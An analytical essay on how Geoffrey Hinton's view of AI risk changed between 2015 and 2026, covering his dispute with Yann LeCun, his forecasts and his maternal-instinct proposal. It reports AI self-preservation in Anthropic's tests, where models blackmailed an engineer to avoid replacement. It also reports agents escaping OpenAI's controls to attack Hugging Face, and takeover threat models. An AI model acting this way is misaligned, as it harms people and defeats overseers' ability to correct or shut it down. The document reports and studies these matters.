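Hinton wanted governments to treat fake videos, voices and images made with AI like counterfeit money. He pointed out that knowingly passing on forged banknotes is a serious crime. Under his proposal, anyone who made a video with AI and did not label it could go to prison for ten years. He had discussed the idea with the US senator Bernie Sanders, who liked it.

Hinton relied more on the companies to keep superintelligent AI under control. He thought their researchers would learn more by running many small experiments on systems as they developed them than philosophers could by speculating. He estimated that 99% of the money went into making AI more powerful and 1% into work on its dangers, and said the split should be more like 50-50. He did not say how governments might enforce that split.

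Hinton did not sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. He thought the letter might be a sensible way to get media attention, but he considered the pause completely unrealistic because AI was too useful in medicine, weather forecasting and solar cell design, and because, as he told Lazarus, China would not stop if the West did.

His trust in the companies is hard to reconcile with his own account of how they compete. He said Google had responsibly held back its chatbots while it led the field, then had "no choice" but to release them once Microsoft had OpenAI's technology. A company under that pressure has little reason to spend half its money on safety unless its rivals do the same, and only governments could make them all do it.

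### Fused minds and next steps

Weights can't be copied from one brain to another, and for the same reason, a brain implant meant to fuse human and artificial intelligence could not simply load a model's weights into a person's brain. The implant might let the person exchange messages with a machine faster than by speaking or typing, but the brain would still have to learn from those messages in its own way.

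Hinton then tried to persuade other people to work on the problem. In a *Guardian* interview reprinted by Technology Times, he said "I'm not a policy guy" and asked for the best minds in AI, especially those who understand the details, to think hard about the danger. He had no solution himself. He told an audience at King's College, Cambridge, that he had "decided to shout fire" but did not know "which way to run", Lambert reported.

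### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the fears were baseless. He had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and had been his friend for decades. According to the New Statesman (2023), LeCun had tweeted on 2 April that an AI takeover was very improbable and "preventable rather easily". His two main reasons concerned what language models understand and what machines would want.

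LeCun argued that a system must be able to act on the physical world to understand it, which a language model cannot do. Hinton replied that this was "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who cannot act on black holes. Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023) quotes the exchange from Lambert's interview. The joke doesn't quite answer LeCun, because astrophysicists spend years handling ordinary objects before they think about black holes. Hinton made a better argument to PBS, where he said that a program cannot predict the next word really well unless it understands what someone is saying.

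He thought this understanding was more like intuition than logic. If all cats had to be one sex and all dogs the other, he said, it would feel more natural to make the cats female, because the brain's pattern of activity for "cat" is more like its pattern for "woman". By 2024 he had found that women were less sure of this than men.

Without acquiring bodies, language models have become much better at reasoning since 2023, which counts against LeCun on this point. But as *Marginal Revolution* observed, AI could be highly dangerous even if it differed from the human mind in some basic way. A system that plans well and persuades people could take control whether or not it understands anything in LeCun's sense.

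The disagreement about goals matters more. In an interview with The Hub, LeCun said that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy. He said orangutans have no such desire, and machines need not have it either, since people will design them. According to AI Business, he also told *MIT Technology Review* that even among humans, the most dominating are "definitely not the smartest".

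Hinton meant his argument about subgoals to answer this. A machine with no desire to dominate anyone might still seek control because control is useful. In the Edinburgh interview he added that an intelligent robot's builders would have to give it some sense of self-preservation so that it didn't damage itself, and he called this the start of a "slippery path" to the robot having its own desires. LeCun is right that designers don't have to build in a lust for power, but they may not be able to prevent one from developing.

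By July 2025 Hinton was citing experiments in answer to LeCun. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) describes an interview in which he pointed to language models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. He put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 20% within 20 years. Anthropic had published tests of this kind that May and June. In one, a model working as an email assistant at a fictional company learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of this test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had invented the situation and deliberately left the model few other options, so the figure doesn't show how often models would do this in ordinary use. The model may also have been imitating stories in its training data. But nobody had designed it to blackmail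 people, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's confidence that machines will want only what their makers intend.

Hinton's forecast had not softened by June 2026, when *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported him as saying that AI systems would soon be much smarter than people. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) reports that he wants developers to deal with this by building something like a maternal instinct into AI. He had told Lazarus in 2023 that the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. His proposal brings him closer to LeCun, because it relies on people to decide what machines will care about. LeCun expects that to be fairly easy, whereas Hinton said in 2024 that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent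 beings under control.

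## How did his view of AI risk change between the interviews, and why?

Hinton had said for years that people would find it hard to control machines more intelligent than themselves. He had also thought such machines were decades away, largely because he believed the brain learned better than any computer. Between his two interviews with Abbeel, he gave up that belief about the brain and came to think the danger might arrive in his lifetime.

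### Before the resignation

In November 2015 the *New Yorker* reported a conversation between Hinton and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had warned of an AI takeover. Hinton said he had no hope, because he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. He did not expect AI to reach human level before 2070. When the reporter asked whether people could control it, Hinton answered that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, though a baby could control its mother. He kept working on AI anyway because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

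Hinton had made a central argument of his 2023 warning eight years earlier, including the example of the baby, but he did not see it as urgent then. He acted instead on the danger of autonomous weapons, joining other Canadian researchers in 2017 to ask Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to support an international ban.

He was just as relaxed about timing in April 2022, when the hosts of Theory and Practice asked him whether true AI was close, though not about danger. He said he always believed it was about five years away, and joked that this time he had only five years left himself. More seriously, he said he was wary of predicting anything beyond five years. His greatest hope for AI, that people would accept that his kind of learning worked, had already come true.

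That June, listeners of The Robot Brains Podcast asked Hinton about AI becoming too successful, machine consciousness and the importance of a body.

In January 2023, Brooke Gladstone of WNYC Studios asked Hinton directly about the dangers of AI. He named autonomous weapons and said governments were paying for AI development explicitly in order to hurt people. When Gladstone asked for a subtler worry, he again declined to look more than five years ahead and talked about protein structures and weather forecasts. He thought some kind of symbiosis between people and AI was likely and would make people "far more competent". He said all this would be good in a sensible society, but he was less sure about the existing one. He did not mention machines taking control. He also addressed the listeners' question about bodies, saying that a machine could in principle think without ever having sensed or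 moved, though sensory input made an intelligent system much easier to build.

In an interview CBS published on 25 March 2023, Hinton told Brook Silva-Braga that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. He now thought it might take 20 years or less, and would not completely rule out five. He agreed that computers might be close to having their own ideas for improving themselves, and said nobody knew whether people could control that. When Silva-Braga asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, Hinton laughed, put it between zero and 100%, and said it was "not inconceivable".

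Many news stories repeated those two words without the rest of the answer. Hinton went on to say that sensible people would try to develop AI so that this didn't happen, and that he was worried about a political system that needed everybody to be sensible. Just before, he had been talking about what Vladimir Putin would do with autonomous weapons. In March he was still at least as worried about bad governments as about machines that people couldn't control. Six weeks later he was telling audiences that machines might take over even if no one misused them.

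### What he reversed and what he kept

Hinton told Lazarus that he had believed brains were better "for 49 of the 50 years I was working on it." Because he thought the brain was the best learner there is, he tried to improve neural networks by making them more like it, and the forward-forward algorithm of late 2022 was another such attempt. At the *MIT Technology Review* conference on 3 May 2023, he said he had changed his mind completely over the previous few months. He told Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist at the magazine, that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people.

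In both 2022 and 2023, Hinton thought the brain probably did not use backpropagation. That belief alone doesn't settle which method is better. He first took the difference between brains and machines as a sign that machines lacked something, but later came to think they might have something brains lacked. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* (Sotala, 2023) quotes his remark to the *New York Times* that what goes on in these systems may be "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

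Hinton already had much of the evidence for this in 2022. He knew that a few billion weights could hold a working knowledge of 50 languages, and he had called backpropagation too good for the brain. But people seemed to learn far more from each experience, which kept him from ranking the machine above the brain.

In the interview with Heaven, he argued that large language models had removed this advantage. A trained model can often do a new task after seeing a few examples, without any change to its weights. For instance, given a few sentences rewritten according to an invented rule, it will often apply the rule to the next sentence. Hinton thought this was the fair comparison, because an adult who picks up a new task quickly also relies on decades of earlier learning.

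The comparison is only half fair, because the model had already learned from far more text than any person could read. It does show that a network can learn new tasks quickly once it has learned a great deal, which is enough to make it formidable. Hinton's 2022 view may still be right on the narrower question of whether people or networks learn more from each experience.

### Which explanation fits the dates?

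On the Big Technology podcast in June 2026, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, Hinton said that two things together had made him realise the danger of AI. One was seeing that chatbots, particularly Google's, could explain why a joke was funny. He had long treated this as a test of real understanding, since a person has to know a lot about the world to get a joke.

This explanation alone is hard to square with the timing. Google announced PaLM, a large language model that could explain jokes and is very probably one of those he meant, in April 2022, two months before the first Abbeel interview came out and about a year before he raised the alarm. In between, he presented a learning method for brain-like hardware at a major conference. He also no longer doubted that the models understood things. In January 2023 he told Gladstone that he had asked ChatGPT to describe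 losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. It wrote that all socks are endowed with certain inalienable rights "by their manufacturer". He said that to make that substitution, it had to understand that a manufacturer is to a sock what God is to people in the original. Yet in the same conversation his chief worry was weapons. He also said ChatGPT was not much more capable than existing systems, so its release in November 2022 is unlikely to have caused his alarm.

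The other reason came from his own work. *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of notes on him, quotes an interview in which he says he changed his mind "because of the research I was doing at Google". While trying to design analog language models that would use much less power, he "began to fully realize the advantage of being digital". Analog machines can't make exact copies of their weights, so anyone designing one has to consider how much exact copying matters, and he concluded that it matters a great deal.

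This explanation fits the dates better, since he was working on mortal computation through 2022 and his view changed within months. But he knew the facts well before they alarmed him. In April 2022 he was already describing digital weights as immortal, and in January 2023 he explained to Gladstone how 10,000 copies of a network could share their learning. When she remarked that computers were telepathic, he agreed and showed no alarm.

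Hinton most likely changed his view only when he combined two ideas in early 2023. Chatbots that could tell jokes had convinced him that digital networks could understand, and the analog project had shown him that these networks had an advantage brains could never copy. This would also explain why his own accounts give slightly different dates. The *New York Times* placed the change in 2022, when the models were impressing him, while he told the conference it had happened over the past few months. He may also have remembered the change as neater than it was. He told the newspaper he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but five weeks earlier he had given Silva-Braga a range that started at 20 years.

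His freedom to speak after leaving Google explains less of the change. He had mentioned self-censorship as one reason to go, but he was still working there when he told the *New Yorker* he was hopeless and when he told CBS that extinction was not inconceivable. Leaving probably affected how often and how bluntly he spoke, and it left him free to choose his subject. In 2024 he told the University of Edinburgh that he had concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other risks, while many dismissed this one as science fiction. The time he spends discussing AI takeover is therefore a poor guide to how much more he fears it than, say, autonomous weapons.

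### A change of subject as well

Some of the contrast between the two Robot Brains interviews comes from the questions. The chapters the podcast listed for 1 June 2022 cover brains, learning, hardware and Hinton's life. Spending 83 minutes on questions about topics such as spikes and sleep doesn't show that Hinton was untroubled by AI. When Abbeel interviewed him again in May 2023, Hinton's resignation had been front-page news, and AI's dangers were the reason for the episode.

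The January 2023 interview is a better baseline, because Gladstone gave Hinton two openings to raise an AI takeover and then asked about the "singularity", the idea that AI might transform what it means to be human. Hinton didn't raise a takeover any of the three times. In March, when asked a similar question, he called extinction conceivable and shortened his timetable. Those two interviews, about two months apart, are the strongest evidence that his beliefs changed as well as the subject.

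A favourite anecdote of his shows both kinds of change. In April 2022 he told the GV podcast that happy people underestimate the chance of something terrible happening to them, paranoid people overestimate it, and the mildly depressed get it about right. He counted himself among the mildly depressed, and said this was why he was always critical of his own scientific ideas. In May 2023 he applied the same pessimism to a much larger subject, telling Heaven much the same story about the prospects for superintelligence and ending it, "I'm mildly depressed. Which is why I'm scared."

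### From 2023 to 2026

Hinton still held the new view in June 2025, when he told Steven Bartlett on a podcast that he had been "quite slow to understand some of the risks" (The Singju Post, 2025). The risk from weapons had always been obvious to him, but only in the last few years had he seen a real and fairly near risk that AI might become smarter than people and make them irrelevant. Others had recognised this possibility 20 years before, but the worry had seemed silly when neural networks were so poor at vision and language. He said that he changed his mind because he realised how far digital intelligence surpassed the biological kind, whereas the public changed its mind because of ChatGPT.

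His forecasts since 2015 are hard to compare, because he has been estimating different things over different periods.

| Date | When AI might match or overtake people | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No sooner than 2070 | No figure |
| March 2023 | 20 years or less | Extinction "not inconceivable" |
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 50%, as a rule of thumb |
| December 2024 | Probably within 20 years | 10% to 20% for extinction within 30 years |
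| July 2025 | No figure | 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years |
| October 2026 | "A couple of years" left to adapt | 10% to 20% for extinction in the coming decades |

Hinton's expected timeline for AI has shortened much more than the risk he quotes has changed. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in April 2025 he said AI had developed even faster than he expected, and pointed to the progress of AI agents. He has steadily quoted an existential risk of 10% to 20%, but in 2024 he explained that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he quoted a lower figure because people he respected thought the risk was smaller. That deference is reasonable, but it means the figure usually attributed to him isn't quite his own.

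Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the figure had no grounding in science and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He added that people had recently dismissed rogue AI agents that communicate with each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". Agents that had escaped OpenAI's controls had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

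Huang has a point about one famous forecast. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He later told the BBC that he had been off by a factor of two or perhaps three. But his forecasts were too early for radiology and too late for general intelligence, so his record doesn't justify simply discounting his warnings as alarmist. No experiment can produce a risk estimate like the 10% to 20%, and Huang's complaint would apply equally to a claim that the risk is zero.

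A few weeks later, Hinton did make a specific prediction. He told the *Guardian* that AI, acting alone or for criminals, would cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl "either later this year or next year", meaning by the end of 2027. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) explains that he meant an attack on energy systems that brings down power grids or the financial system for a long time. He thought the world would recover and its leaders would finally pay attention.

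In the same interview he suggested that humankind might have been better off never developing AI, though he denied being a "doomer". That is bleaker than the slight regrets he expressed in 2023, but it doesn't amount to blaming himself. He told the BBC that he would not undo his part, because others would have developed AI without him and he might have sped it up by only a week or so.

At a public lecture in Toronto that November, he said that he and his peers had assumed throughout their careers that networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, also reports him as saying that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. That assumption is hard to reconcile with his gloomy remarks of 2015. He may have separated the technology, which he expected to be good, from the governments that would use it, or he may have given little thought to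 something he didn't expect to see.

He now also answers the listeners' question about consciousness. "I believe they're already conscious," he told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. His reasoning goes back at least to April 2022, when he told the GV podcast that there is nothing "spooky" about mental states. Someone who reports seeing pink elephants, he said, is describing what the world would have to be like for their brain to be in its present state. In talks from 2024 on, he applied this to a chatbot with a camera. If a prism bends the light and the chatbot points to the wrong place, it could say that it had the subjective experience of the object being off to one side, using the words as people do. The example won't convince anyone who thinks experience involves more than this. According to CEOInterviews, he seldom stresses the point because it puts people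 off his warnings about safety. Those warnings don't depend on it, since a machine could take control without being conscious.

Hinton has shown one sign of greater optimism. In 2024 he told his Edinburgh interviewers that keeping superintelligent beings under control was "improbable, but maybe possible". By June 2026, CEOInterviews reports, he was more hopeful than a year or two before that developers could design AI to care about people. His model is a mother whose baby controls her, the one exception he had allowed in 2015. One objection is that a superintelligent machine could rewrite its own code to remove its maternal instinct. According to Zhao, Hinton replies that most mothers would not switch off their maternal instincts even if they could and life would be easier without them. This reply works only if developers get the instinct right to begin with, and nobody has shown how to do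 that.

He is hopeful about what people could do, but much less hopeful that they will do it. He complained on the same podcast that almost no resources were going into making AI care about people. When Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him in November 2026 whether AI might really exterminate humanity, he said there was "a significant chance of that", and that people could still do a lot to prevent it. He wanted companies to slow down. A month earlier, Constantin reports, he and Yoshua Bengio had signed an open letter with about 400 scientists. The signatories want a global agency to decide how securely companies must confine models with hacking skills, and to log every failure. In 2023 he had declined to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause.
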